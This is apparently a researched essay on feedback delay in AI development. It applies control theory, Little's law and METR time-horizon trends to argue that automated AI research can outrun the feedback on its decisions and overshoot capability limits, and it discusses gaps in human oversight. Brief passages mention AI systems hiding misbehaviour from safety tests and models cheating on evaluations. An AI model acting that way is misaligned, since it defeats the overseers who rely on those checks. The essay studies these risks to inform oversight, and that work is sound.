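# When automated AI research moves faster than the feedback on its decisions

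## Fast decisions and late feedback in AI development

In AI development, feedback delay is the time from making a design decision to learning its effect. A design decision is any choice that shapes a later AI system, such as a change to its training data, its code, its training method or the tests it has to pass. The effects of some decisions appear within minutes, while others appear only after a training run of weeks or months, or after the public has used the finished system for a while. Developers have always faced this delay, but until recently people made the decisions, and they worked slowly too. AI systems are now taking over much of the work. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, according to its June 2026 account, *When AI builds itself*.

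Two older fields study decision-makers who act before they see the results of their earlier decisions. Control theory is the mathematics of systems that correct themselves by measuring their own errors, such as thermostats and autopilots. System dynamics applies similar ideas to companies, projects and economies. Both predict that, under certain conditions, corrections will go too far, swings will widen instead of dying out, or undiscovered errors will accumulate. The mathematics is clear, but it is much less clear whether those conditions hold in AI laboratories.

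Suppose a research agent, an AI system that plans, runs and analyses experiments with little human help, raises the share of computer code in a model's training data. It trains a very small model on the new mixture, sees the score go up within minutes, and keeps the change. Over the following weeks it makes ten more changes to the training recipe, tuning each one with the extra code already in place. Then the company trains a large model, and about three months after the original change its staff learn that the extra code does nothing useful at full size. The ten later changes may still be good, but nobody can tell which are without further runs.

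The small test in this story is a fast proxy, a cheap measure that stands in for the slow result the developers care about. Validation is evidence that a decision has its intended effect at the scale and in the setting that matter. For three months the agent had proxy results and no validation. Something similar happened in a project Anthropic published in April 2026, in which Claude agents worked on the safety problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

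*DAGLoop* (2026) describes a more cautious research agent, which splits a method into components, records how they depend on each other, and starts a component only after accepting everything it depends on. But if a laboratory required a full-scale run before each acceptance, a chain of eleven changes at twelve weeks each would take 132 weeks, or about two and a half years. The agent therefore has to rely mostly on quick tests when accepting components, so waiting for acceptance protects only against errors that quick tests can reveal.

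### How long the answers take

Code tests give the quickest feedback. They automatically check that a program runs and gives the expected output, usually in seconds or minutes, though large codebases take longer. They can show whether the code does what its author intended, but not whether that was the right thing to do.

Small experiments take hours. In *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026), which examines how generative models learn rules, one small language model took about 50 minutes per run, and the slowest model took about 48 hours. The experiments in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) were somewhat larger. A model with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) needed 9.9 hours on 80 processors, and a model with 3 billion parameters, trained on five times as much text, needed 40 hours on 160.

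Large training runs take weeks or months. One training phase for the language model in *EngGPT2* (2026) lasted about 23 days on up to 512 processors, and a later phase took seven days. That model cost an estimated €500,000 to train, which is little by the standards of the leading companies. The research group Epoch AI found that training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimated that runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense, and projected that training runs for the leading models would reach that length around 2027.

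The nine-month figure comes from a trade-off: a developer who starts later has less time to train but can use better chips and algorithms. Suppose these together improve at a continuous rate *g*, and the developer wants to finish by a fixed date. A run of length *T* then delivers effective computation in proportion to *T*·e^(−*gT*), which is greatest at *T* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI's median estimates are a threefold yearly gain from algorithms and a 1.35-fold gain from hardware, which give *g* = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4 per year and a longest sensible run of 8.6 months. If research agents doubled *g*, the longest sensible run would shrink to a little over four months. Faster progress would therefore shorten the delay, but halving the delay does not offset a tenfold rise in decisions.

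Safety testing looks for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. Some of it can begin on unfinished versions of a model, but the final version can't be tested until training ends. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the public announcement, but the company also has to do all its other release work in that time. Completed tests can also be inconclusive. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems that hide misbehaviour can make it hard to judge whether safety is improving.

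Feedback from public use comes last and has no fixed end. A fault can take down a service on the first day or appear a year later in a use nobody had imagined. Chan and colleagues observe that understanding a new technology's effects and working out a response already takes years. The philosopher Toby Ord considers the full cycle in which one AI system helps build a better one, which then helps build the next. He calls the length of one cycle the generation time and says it could be months or years.

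### Counting decisions in flight

Three quantities describe the situation. The decision rate is the number of design decisions per unit of time. The feedback delay is the time until the effect of a decision is known. Decisions in flight are those that developers have already made and built upon without yet knowing their effects. Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961 for queues of every kind, connects them:

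number in flight = decision rate × feedback delay

The law concerns long-run averages. It holds regardless of the order in which decisions get their answers or how much the delays vary, provided that, over time, answers come back as fast as decisions go out. A team that makes 5 decisions a week and waits 12 weeks for each answer has an average of 60 decisions awaiting answers. If research agents raise the rate to 50 a week and the wait stays the same, it has 600. To get back to 60 at the new pace, the team would have to cut the wait to about eight days.

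The number of decisions in flight measures exposure to mistakes, not the damage they cause. If one decision in twenty is wrong, 60 in flight contain 3 undetected mistakes on average and 600 contain 30, though most of these might be harmless. Exposure also depends on the mix of decisions. Suppose that of the 50 weekly decisions, tests settle 45 within a day and only 5 have to wait for a large run. The 45 fast decisions then add about 6 to the number in flight and the 5 slow ones add 60, for a total of 66. A tenfold rise in the pace of coding therefore need not raise exposure tenfold. The increase depends on whether quick tests can settle the extra decisions, and the training recipe in the opening example seemed to be a decision they could settle until the large run.

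### Late answers and too few answers

A shortage of answers can have two causes. Feedback delay is how late an answer comes, and checking capacity is how many answers an organisation can produce in a given time.

In mathematics, feedback is late almost entirely because the capacity to check results is limited. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal model on 6 October 2026, and that three were removed a day later because of a sign error. A proof is already right or wrong when it is written, and finding out which only takes the work of checking it, so more readers or more proof-checking software will produce the answer sooner.

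Suppose the team in the earlier example, which makes 50 decisions a week, has reviewers who can assess only 40. The backlog grows by 10 a week and reaches 520 after a year, so decisions wait longer and longer for review. Hiring more reviewers fixes this. But reviewers can't learn by reading what a training recipe does at a scale where nobody has tried it. If each assessment also needs the outcome of a twelve-week run, the wait can't fall below twelve weeks, however many reviewers the team hires.

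Capacity and delay interact. One large run can test eleven changes at once, but it shows only their combined effect. Finding which change caused a problem by leaving out one at a time takes eleven more runs. With enough processors, the laboratory can do them all in parallel, but the answer still arrives a full run later. Buying more processors can also reduce the delay, up to a point, by shortening each run.

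Writers on AI oversight mostly focus on capacity. Chan and colleagues define an oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets, and note that automated researchers will produce more experiments, code and decisions to review per unit of time. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) comes closer to addressing delay. It defines control lag as a condition in which the time between consequential changes to deployed systems is shorter than the time needed to assess them and respond. This response time combines waiting for evidence with analyzing it, although the two delays have different remedies. The paper limits the conclusions it draws from control lag, because existing safeguards may already cover a change and a developer can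 postpone deployment.

### Three possible harms

Over-correction is the best-known harm of late feedback in control theory. Suppose users complain that a model refuses too many harmless requests. The developers adjust the training data, but the next model is already in training without the adjustment, and it draws the same complaints. They adjust the data once or twice more. When they release a model trained with all the adjustments, it refuses too little. This is called overshoot, which means going past a target because the signal to stop comes late. Its severity depends on the delay and on the gain, which is how strongly the decision-maker corrects for an observed error. If delay and gain together exceed a certain limit, each correction leaves a larger error than the one before.

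Whether late feedback causes oscillation also depends on memory. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) simulates an institution that punishes misbehaving agents after a lag. Agents that reacted only to the latest alarm signal, which was already out of date, oscillated most easily. Agents that learned from past punishments oscillated less easily, and agents with a fixed policy did not oscillate at all. This simplified society is only an analogy for AI research, but it suggests asking whether a research team or research agent remembers the corrections it has already made that have yet to take effect.

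Over-correction can do harm even when feedback isn't delayed. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, consider a language model that repeatedly revises its own answers. Each round repairs some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. Revision helps only if the share of wrong answers repaired is more than accuracy/(1 − accuracy) times the share of right answers spoiled. That factor rises from 4 at 80% accuracy to 19 at 95%, so the better the model already is, the more easily revision makes it worse.

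Developers can also build on hidden errors, a problem that arises even when nobody makes a correction. These errors are in undiscovered rework, which is work that its makers believe is finished but that contains errors nobody has found yet. In the opening example, the first change was one such error, and the ten later changes made it harder to remove. If each of the eleven changes independently had a 90% chance of working at full scale, the chance that all eleven would work would be about 31%. The harm depends on how closely later work relies on earlier work. Eleven unrelated bug fixes with the same failure rate would need only one or two repairs.

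Developers can also pass a limit before the warning arrives, and some limits are hard to recross, such as building a model able to do serious damage outside the laboratory. Ord argues that if self-improving AI makes larger jumps in ability with each release, society loses the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through dense fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that slowing to 50 is not enough and the driver has to stop. The distance the car travels before the driver brakes is again rate times delay. If two seconds pass between seeing the edge and braking, the car covers 50 metres at 90 km/h and 28 metres at 50 km/h, so slowing down saves the driver only if they can see further than 28 metres.

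Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his critic disagree about how far ahead developers can see. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that present models already reveal a great deal about what can go wrong with stronger ones, so an extra year or two of study would greatly reduce the danger.

### Who has made the argument

Most parts of this argument have been published, but by different people. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of researchers, officials and company staff, warns that faster research leaves people less time to review results and to notice, understand and intervene when something goes wrong. Amodei fears that self-improvement could outrun the ability to understand and control AI systems, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposes legal speed limits on it. Chan and colleagues add that rapid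 progress may push government decision-makers into hasty or overly broad restrictions.

A few writers borrow vocabulary from the older fields. The essay *Recursive Self-Improvement and the Ancient Problem of Control* argues, in the style of system dynamics, that checking has to keep up with whatever amplifies growth. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* uses control theory and recommends restricting systems that modify themselves in response to their own results, but it doesn't discuss how late those results arrive.

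The formal models do include delay, but they put it to another use. Li and colleagues let *A* stand for the quality of AI software and suppose that an improvement speeds up research only after a deployment time *D*:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *A*(*t*)^(1−β) · (*k* · *A*(*t* − *D*))^λ

Here λ measures the returns to research effort, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and *c* and *k* are constants. With no delay, and λ greater than β, *A* becomes infinite at a finite date. Any fixed delay above zero prevents that, though growth remains extremely fast. With a three-month delay and their illustrative values, the logarithm of *A* doubles about every 6.4 months. Ord reaches the same conclusion by counting trips round the loop, finding that growth cannot become infinite in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*,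 derives a reproduction number, the factor by which a small gain in research ability multiplies from one development cycle to the next. More research effort cannot make a gain multiply by more than that factor per cycle, so the length of the cycle limits how fast gains can compound.

Delay slows progress in all three models, and none of them includes decisions that turn out to be wrong. Li and colleagues assume that every improvement is positive, and their claims do not cover processes with setbacks. They also model a race between capability and oversight, but as a separate system without delay. A formal model of the whole argument would need decisions that can fail, a delay before each failure is discovered, and later decisions that depend on earlier ones. None of these works combines all three, so the claim that AI research can move faster than the feedback on its decisions currently relies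 on theory and evidence from other fields.

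## Mathematical theory: what delay does to a feedback loop

The simplest model of late feedback has one error, one decision-maker and one fixed delay. Physicists and biologists use this model, which is not specific to AI, as a first approximation to many more complicated systems with delays. It gives an exact limit beyond which stronger correction makes an error worse, and we can easily work out from that limit what a faster decision-maker would have to change to stay safe.

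### One error, one gain, one delay

Let *x* be the error, the distance between where something is and where it should be. For a language model, it could be the number of percentage points by which the model refuses too many harmless requests. The decision-maker pushes the error down in proportion to its size, but sees only the value it had a time *τ* ago:

d*x*/d*t* = −*k* · *x*(*t* − *τ*)

The left side is the speed at which the error changes. The gain *k* is the fraction of the observed error that the decision-maker removes per unit of time. With a gain of 0.05 per week, staff who see an error of 10 points make changes that lower it by half a point a week. Without delay, the error would shrink exponentially at any positive gain, and a higher gain would always be better.

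To find out what happens with a delay, try a solution of the form *x* = e^(*λt*). The error shrinks if *λ* is negative, grows if it is positive, and oscillates if *λ* is a complex number. Putting this into the equation gives *λ* = −*k* · e^(−*λτ*). Multiplying by *τ* and writing *y* for *λτ* turns it into

*y* · e^*y* = −*kτ*

so the behaviour depends only on the product *kτ*. A loop with twice the gain and half the delay does exactly the same thing, only twice as fast. Wang (2014), in *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions*, derives the two important values of *kτ* from here with elementary mathematics.

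For real *y*, the left side has a minimum of −1/e, at *y* = −1. A solution without oscillation therefore exists only if *kτ* is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. Up to that value, the error dies away smoothly without crossing zero, because the decision-maker corrects gently enough that an old reading is still roughly right when the correction takes effect. At exactly 1/e, the error eventually shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 per delay, the fastest smooth decay possible. According to Wang, the same condition has appeared in studies of how houseflies and tiger beetles steer when they chase something.

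When *kτ* is between 1/e and π/2, the error oscillates and settles. As the error reaches zero, the decision-maker still sees the positive error from one delay earlier and keeps correcting in the same direction, so the error overshoots. The same thing then happens in reverse, but each swing is smaller than the last. At *kτ* = 1, a full oscillation takes about 4.7 delays, and the next one is 22% as large.

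At the upper limit the swings neither shrink nor grow, so *λ* is a purely imaginary number i*ω*, where *ω* is the frequency of the oscillation. The real part of the equation requires cos(*ωτ*) = 0, and the imaginary part requires *ω* = *k* · sin(*ωτ*). Together they give *ωτ* = π/2 and *ω* = *k*, so the limit is *kτ* = π/2, or about 1.57. One full cycle takes exactly four delays, a relation also given in *Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations* (2022). Each reading is therefore a quarter of a cycle old, so the decision-maker sees the peak error, and makes the largest correction, when the actual error is zero.

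The loop is unstable when *kτ* exceeds π/2. At *kτ* = 2, the swings nearly double in size with every cycle. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) lists the same regimes with the gain scaled to 1.

With a delay of 12 weeks, a team can remove up to 3.1% of the reported error each week and the error will shrink smoothly. Between 3.1% and 13.1% a week, the error will swing but settle. Removing a fifth each week may sound moderate, but it would make the error grow.

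### Counting in decisions

Developers make separate decisions, so it is useful to have the same loop in steps. Let *x*(*n*) be the error at decision number *n*, let *a* be the fraction of the reported error that each decision removes, and let every report be *d* decisions old:

*x*(*n*+1) = *x*(*n*) − *a* · *x*(*n*−*d*)

Trying *x*(*n*) = *z*^*n* gives *z*^(*d*+1) − *z*^*d* + *a* = 0, and the error dies away only if every solution *z* has a size below 1. *PipeMare* (2019), a paper on training neural networks with out-of-date information, proves that this happens when *a* lies between 0 and

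2 · sin(π / (2(2*d*+1)))

The 1/e limit also has a stepwise version. The error can die away without oscillating only if the equation has a positive solution *z*, which requires *a* to be at most *d*^*d*/(*d*+1)^(*d*+1). *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (2009) uses the same expression in a sufficient condition for stability.

| Delay in decisions (*d*) | Largest *a* without oscillation | Limit on *a* for stability |
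|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.149 |
| 100 | 0.0037 | 0.0156 |

With a correction of 0.3, each decision subtracts 30% of the reported error. If the error has stood at 10 for some time and the delay is one decision, the error goes 7, 4, 1.9, 0.7, 0.13, then dips to about −0.1 and settles at zero. If the delay is ten decisions, the first eleven all rest on reports of 10, so each subtracts 3 and the error reaches −23. It bottoms out at −26.6 after 14 decisions and has swung to +62.5 by the 32nd. The two cases differ only in the number of decisions made during the delay.

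A laboratory would be in the second case if research agents made it decide ten times as fast while its large training runs took as long as before and its corrections stayed the same size. If each correction also shrinks tenfold, to 0.03, it falls below the 0.035 in the table and the error dies away without oscillating. Deciding faster is therefore harmless in this model as long as the corrections shrink in about the same proportion. At long delays, the loop is stable only if the product *a* · *d* stays below about π/2. Since *d* is the number of decisions whose results are still pending, *a* · *d* is roughly the total correction still pending, as a multiple of the reported error.

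But smaller corrections limit how fast the error shrinks. The fastest smooth decay reduces it by a factor of about 2.7 per delay, however many decisions fit into that time, so a laboratory that decides ten times as often will not remove this error any sooner. The extra decisions can help only with errors that quick tests can reveal.

Shrinking the corrections also takes coordination. Suppose ten research agents read the same report that a model refuses too often, and each, without knowing about the others, removes 3% of the reported error per round. Each agent looks cautious, but together they remove 30% per round, and with a delay of ten rounds they produce the widening swings just described. To avoid this, each agent would have to divide its correction by the number of agents working on the same error, or the laboratory would have to assign each error to a single owner.

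### Phase margin and delay margin

A feedback loop can be stable but so close to its limit that a small change makes it unstable. Engineers measure the distance to that limit with stability margins, a standard topic in textbooks such as *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008).

Suppose the error rises and falls in a regular wave. The corrections form a wave of their own. A prompt correction opposes the error, but one that lags by half a cycle, or 180 degrees, reinforces it. The phase margin is the further lag that the loop could take on before reaching 180 degrees, at the frequency where the returning wave is exactly as large as the original. In the simple loop that frequency is *k*. Corrections there change the speed of the error and not its level, which already costs 90 degrees, and the delay costs another *kτ* radians:

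phase margin = 90° − 57.3° · *kτ*

The delay margin expresses the same distance as an amount of time. It is the extra delay, here π/(2*k*) − *τ*, that would bring the loop to its limit.

Suppose two teams each wait 12 weeks for results. The first has a gain of 0.05 per week, which gives it a phase margin of 56 degrees and a delay margin of 19 weeks. The second has a gain of 0.10 per week, which gives it a delay margin of less than four weeks and a phase margin of 21 degrees, below the 30 to 60 degrees that engineers commonly aim for. If a large training run slips by a month, the first team's feedback loop stays stable and the second team's becomes unstable.

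### Errors that grow by themselves

So far the error has stayed where it was whenever nobody acted. Some errors don't. Suppose coding agents use existing code as a pattern for new code, and the number of copies of a security flaw doubles every month. The error then grows by itself at a rate *p*, which is ln 2 divided by the doubling time, or 0.69 per month:

d*x*/d*t* = *p* · *x*(*t*) − *k* · *x*(*t* − *τ*)

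Correction can now fail by being too weak as well as too strong. The gain must exceed *p*, or the error grows faster than it is corrected, and the upper limit on the gain is lower than before. At *pτ* = 0.5 the loop is stable only if *kτ* lies between 0.5 and 1.27, and at *pτ* = 1 no gain makes it stable. Correction in proportion to the reported error therefore cannot contain a growing error if the delay is longer than 1/*p*, which is 1.44 doubling times, or a little over six weeks for the copied flaw.

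In the simple loop, an error does not grow by itself, so a small enough gain can reduce it however long the delay. Lowering the gain to make up for a long delay stops working when errors grow by themselves.

A more elaborate controller, built around the exact delay, can handle longer delays but is more sensitive to measurement errors. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, explain this with a person balancing a stick on one hand. The complementary sensitivity function describes how strongly a measurement error at each frequency reappears as an error in the quantity being controlled. At a value of 3, the resulting error is three times as large as the measurement error. Leong and Doyle prove that if errors grow by themselves at rate *p* and the delay is *τ*, the peak of this function is at least e^(*pτ*), whatever the controller does.

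The proof is short. Let *P* be the response of the system, *C* that of the controller, and *s* a complex frequency, whose real part stands for growth and whose imaginary part stands for oscillation. The complementary sensitivity function is

*T*(*s*) = *P*(*s*) · *C*(*s*) · e^(−*τs*) / (1 + *P*(*s*) · *C*(*s*) · e^(−*τs*))

Because *p* is the rate at which the system runs away without any push, the response *P* is infinite at *s* = *p*, and so *T*(*p*) = 1. One factor of *T* is the delay, e^(−*τs*), which equals e^(−*pτ*) at *s* = *p*, so the remaining factors must multiply to e^(*pτ*) there. A delay shifts a wave without shrinking it, so for pure oscillations the delay factor has size 1 and the product of the remaining factors is the same size as *T*. By the maximum modulus principle, a theorem of complex analysis, their product cannot be larger at *s* = *p* than at its peak over the pure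 oscillations. The peak of *T* is therefore at least e^(*pτ*).

For a stick about 1.5 metres long and a human reaction delay of 0.3 seconds, *p* is about 3.2 per second and the floor is 2.6. A stick a quarter as long falls over twice as fast, and the floor rises to 6.7. This explains why a short stick is harder to balance than a long one, as anyone can check with an extendable pointer. Watching a point only a third of the way up the long stick, instead of near the top, raises the floor from 2.6 to about 16, because the stick can swing while that point seems to stand still. A laboratory that measures the wrong thing might have a similar problem on top of its delay, but nobody has worked out an equivalent for AI research.

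A controller also can't escape the effects of delay by being precise at only some frequencies. Leong and Doyle show that reducing amplification in one range of frequencies increases it in another, which engineers call the waterbed effect.

Control theorists have long known that delay makes an unstable system harder to control. Karl Johan Åström worked through an example in 1976, in *Limitations of System Performance Due to Time Delays, Instability and Non-minimum-phase Characteristics*. *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (2021) applies limits of this kind to controllers that learn from data. A more capable research agent might therefore get closer to the floor than a human team, but it could not get below it. Only a shorter delay or slower growth lowers the floor. For the flaw that doubles every month, a three-month delay gives a floor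 of 8, so at the worst frequency a miscount of 10 copies leads to swings of at least 80.

### Passing a limit during exponential growth

Overshoot can also happen without any repeated correction. Suppose a quantity grows exponentially with doubling time *T*₂, and a developer intends to stop it at some limit. If the news that it has reached the limit arrives a time *τ* late, the quantity has by then passed the limit by a factor of

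2^(*τ*/*T*₂)

This is the same number as e^(*pτ*), with *p* as the growth rate, but here it measures how far past a limit the developer goes rather than how much noise is amplified. The number doesn't depend on the gain, so even a developer who stops everything on the day the news arrives has passed the limit by the full factor.

A doubling time for AI ability comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled human takes to do it, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Despite its name, this is not how long an AI system can work alone. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's earlier estimate, for 2019 to early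 2025, was about seven months.

| Delay | Factor past the limit, doubling every 3.6 months | Factor past the limit, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 10.1 | 3.3 |

Suppose a developer wants to stop at systems that can do 40-hour tasks, a full working week's work. If it acts only when systems reach that level, a six-month delay under the faster trend would leave it with systems that can do 127-hour tasks. To stop at 40 hours, it would have to act when systems can do tasks of about 13 hours, or 22 hours under the slower trend.

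Testing alone accounts for little of a six-month delay. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts a typical evaluation at one to two weeks or more. About a thousand test runs could in theory take a day, but the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to check whether the model has cheated. At the faster trend, time horizons grow by about 9% in two weeks. The rest of a long delay would have to come from training, slower kinds of testing, or waiting to see what happens in use.

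*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would put the overshoot factor, estimated here at 3.2, between 2.9 and 3.6. The time horizons were less certain, and one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would not change the overshoot factor, but it matters to anyone who wants to stop at a particular time horizon.

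The choice of tasks has a larger effect than the statistics. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over six months, a doubling time of 109 days gives growth by a factor of 3.2, and one of 89 days gives a factor of 4.1.

A factor of three in task length also may not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length, so at today's horizons a factor of 3.2 probably does correspond to a real and fairly constant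 increase in difficulty. The problem affects the older part of the trend more, because that part passes through the 2-to-30-minute range.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) disputes that such trends describe real research at all. He compares horizons projected from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's grew far more slowly between June and October than the projections did. METR itself says that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that AI does worse on messy ones. If the slower internal growth is the right rate for the ability in question, the overshoot is smaller than 3.2. But the abilities people most want to limit, such as breaking into computer systems, may be closer to METR's clean and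 checkable tasks than to everyday research. The factor of 3.2 is best read as an example of the overshoot that a six-month delay produces at one measured rate of growth.

### Acting on a forecast

A developer who has to act at 13 hours to stop at 40 is relying on a forecast. Control engineers have a standard way to act on forecasts, the Smith predictor, which Otto Smith invented in 1957 for systems with long delays. The controller acts on a model's estimate of the system's current state instead of waiting for the delayed measurement. When the measurement arrives, the controller compares it with the model's prediction for that moment and adds the difference to its estimate.

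In the simple loop this amounts to keeping a list of the corrections in flight:

estimated error now = reported error − corrections made since that report

With the same correction of 0.3, delay of ten decisions and error of 10, the first decision removes 3. The next report still shows 10, but the decision-maker subtracts the 3 already on the list, gets 7, and removes 2.1. The error falls by 30% with every decision and never crosses zero, even though the reports show 10 for eleven decisions in a row. Without the list, the same correction and delay produced the swing to +62.5. A research agent with a complete log of its own changes could keep such a list quite easily, and probably better than a busy human team.

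All this depends on the model being right. Suppose each correction really has *b* times the effect that the model assumes. The size *c* of successive corrections then follows

*c*(*n*+1) = (1 − *a*) · *c*(*n*) − *a* · (*b* − 1) · *c*(*n*−*d*)

If *b* = 1, the last term vanishes and the delay drops out of the equation. If *b* is between 0 and 2, the corrections still die down, so the predictor tolerates a fair amount of error. But if the corrections are three times as strong as assumed, the last term dominates, and at a gain of 0.3 and a delay of ten the swings grow again despite the predictor.

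A correction with no effect does a different kind of damage. The decision-maker subtracts it from the reported error as if it had worked, and has no evidence against this until the delay has passed. The research agent that added code to its training data was in this position, with its small test as the model. Misjudging the delay is harmful too. If the decision-maker underestimates it, corrections drop off the list before their effects appear in the reports, and the decision-maker makes them again.

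Smith's original design also fails for errors that grow on their own, because any small mismatch between the model and the system grows too. Later designs avoid this problem but are still subject to the e^(*pτ*) floor.

In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast that the longest time horizon of any AI model would be 24 hours at the end of the year. The best measured model was then at about five hours. By early March, a new model had been measured at about 12 hours, and the forecast already looked much too low, as Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But the uncertainty on that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues measured public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, which is close to the original median, though the agreement may be partly luck because the two sets of tasks differ.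 Anyone who had doubled their forecast in March because of one noisy measurement might well have over-corrected.

### How well the equations fit AI research

To apply this theory in a laboratory, we have to define *x*, *k* and *τ*. The refusal example fits well. The error *x* can be too high or too low, and staff can move it in either direction by changing the training data. The gain *k* is how much they change the data in response to each reported point of error, and *τ* is the time until a model trained on the new data has been in use long enough to produce reports. Other adjustable properties should behave similarly, such as how long a model's answers are, how readily it flatters people, or how much of its training effort goes into code.

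These equations fit software bugs badly. A bug has no opposite that a programmer could reach by overcorrecting, and fixing it twice does no harm. Late feedback mostly lets bugs and other plain mistakes accumulate, which the equations do not describe.

Even where the mapping works, a single fixed delay is the harsh case. Haskovec also considers spread-out delays, where each correction responds to a mixture of recent and older errors. If the weights on those errors fall off exponentially with age, the error dies away smoothly as long as the gain times the average delay is at most 1/4. Above that it oscillates but never becomes unstable, because differentiating the equation turns it into the equation for a spring with friction, which always comes to rest. With an average delay of 12 weeks, the swings take about 24 weeks to shrink by a factor of 2.7. Feedback on deployed models might look like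 this, with some complaints on the first day and a long tail of later ones. A training run is different because it gives no full-scale result until late in the run.

Fast proxies help in the same way. Suppose a quick test lets staff correct part of the error immediately, with gain *j*, while the rest of the correction waits for the slow result:

d*x*/d*t* = −*j* · *x*(*t*) − *k* · *x*(*t* − *τ*)

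If *j* is at least as large as *k*, the loop is stable at any delay. This is probably the best reason to expect that much of AI development will not oscillate, however fast it gets. But the result applies only to the part of the error that the quick test measures. The rest still follows the original equation, which has only the delayed term.

Real decisions are also discrete. A team cannot adopt a tenth of a new training method, so the advice to shrink each correction tenfold may be impossible to follow. In the extreme case, each report shows only the direction of the error, and the team corrects it at a constant speed *v*. The error then swings between +*vτ* and −*vτ* for ever, again with a cycle of four delays. If a refusal rate moves by half a point a week and the delay is 12 weeks, it swings 6 points to either side of the target and completes a cycle every 48 weeks. At ten times the speed,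 it would in principle swing by 60 points. The swings do not grow from cycle to cycle, but their size is proportional to the pace of change, so speed does matter by itself for decisions of this type.

A model also has many properties, and correcting one can change another. Without such side effects, each property would have its own loop and its own limit, and a laboratory could make ten times as many decisions about ten times as many properties without bringing any loop closer to instability. With side effects, the limit can be lower. Suppose one team corrects refusals and another corrects the length of answers, both with gain *k*. If each correction to refusals pushes length by the same amount in the same direction, and each correction to length pushes refusals by the same amount in the opposite direction, the limit on *kτ* drops from 1.57 to 0.56. Both teams could be well inside the limit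 for a single loop and still drive each other into widening swings. Training changes often have side effects, so this may be a more realistic danger for AI laboratories than one team correcting too hard.

The last difference is that developers can go back to an earlier version. In the equations, a past correction stays in place until new corrections cancel it. A laboratory that keeps its old models and data can go back as soon as it learns that something went wrong, so it loses at most about one delay's worth of work. Growing oscillation takes many cycles to develop, so it is unlikely if developers are willing to go back. However, when hundreds of later decisions rest on the bad one, going back means redoing a lot of work, and staff may prefer to patch the current version, which returns them to the feedback loop the equations describe. Going back also cannot undo damage a model has already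 done outside the laboratory or retrieve weights that somebody has copied.

In practice the swings would also stop growing at some point, because a refusal rate cannot exceed 100% and people notice when a model alternates between extremes. The linear equations describe how the swings start near the target but are of little use for predicting where the growth stops. Finding out how close a particular laboratory is to the limit would require knowing its gain. The records for estimating the gain should exist: each reported error, the change that staff or agents made in response, and the date the effect became known.

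## Engineering projects that build before testing is finished

System dynamics has a standard model, the rework cycle, for the ordinary mistakes that the equations of feedback control leave out. It grew out of studies of large engineering projects that ran late and over budget, and it explains fairly well why a project can look almost finished when it isn't. It is less clear whether building before testing is finished usually makes things worse, and the evidence from weapons programmes is mixed.

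### The rework cycle

Cooper (1993), in *The rework cycle*, describes a project as a set of pools of work, which system dynamics calls stocks, with tasks flowing between them. Every task begins in the stock of work to do. If staff complete it correctly, it moves to work done. Otherwise it moves to undiscovered rework and stays there until a test or a later stage of the project exposes the mistake, which Cooper warns can take months or even years. The task then moves to known rework, where it waits for someone to redo it. The second attempt can fail too, so some tasks go through the cycle several times.

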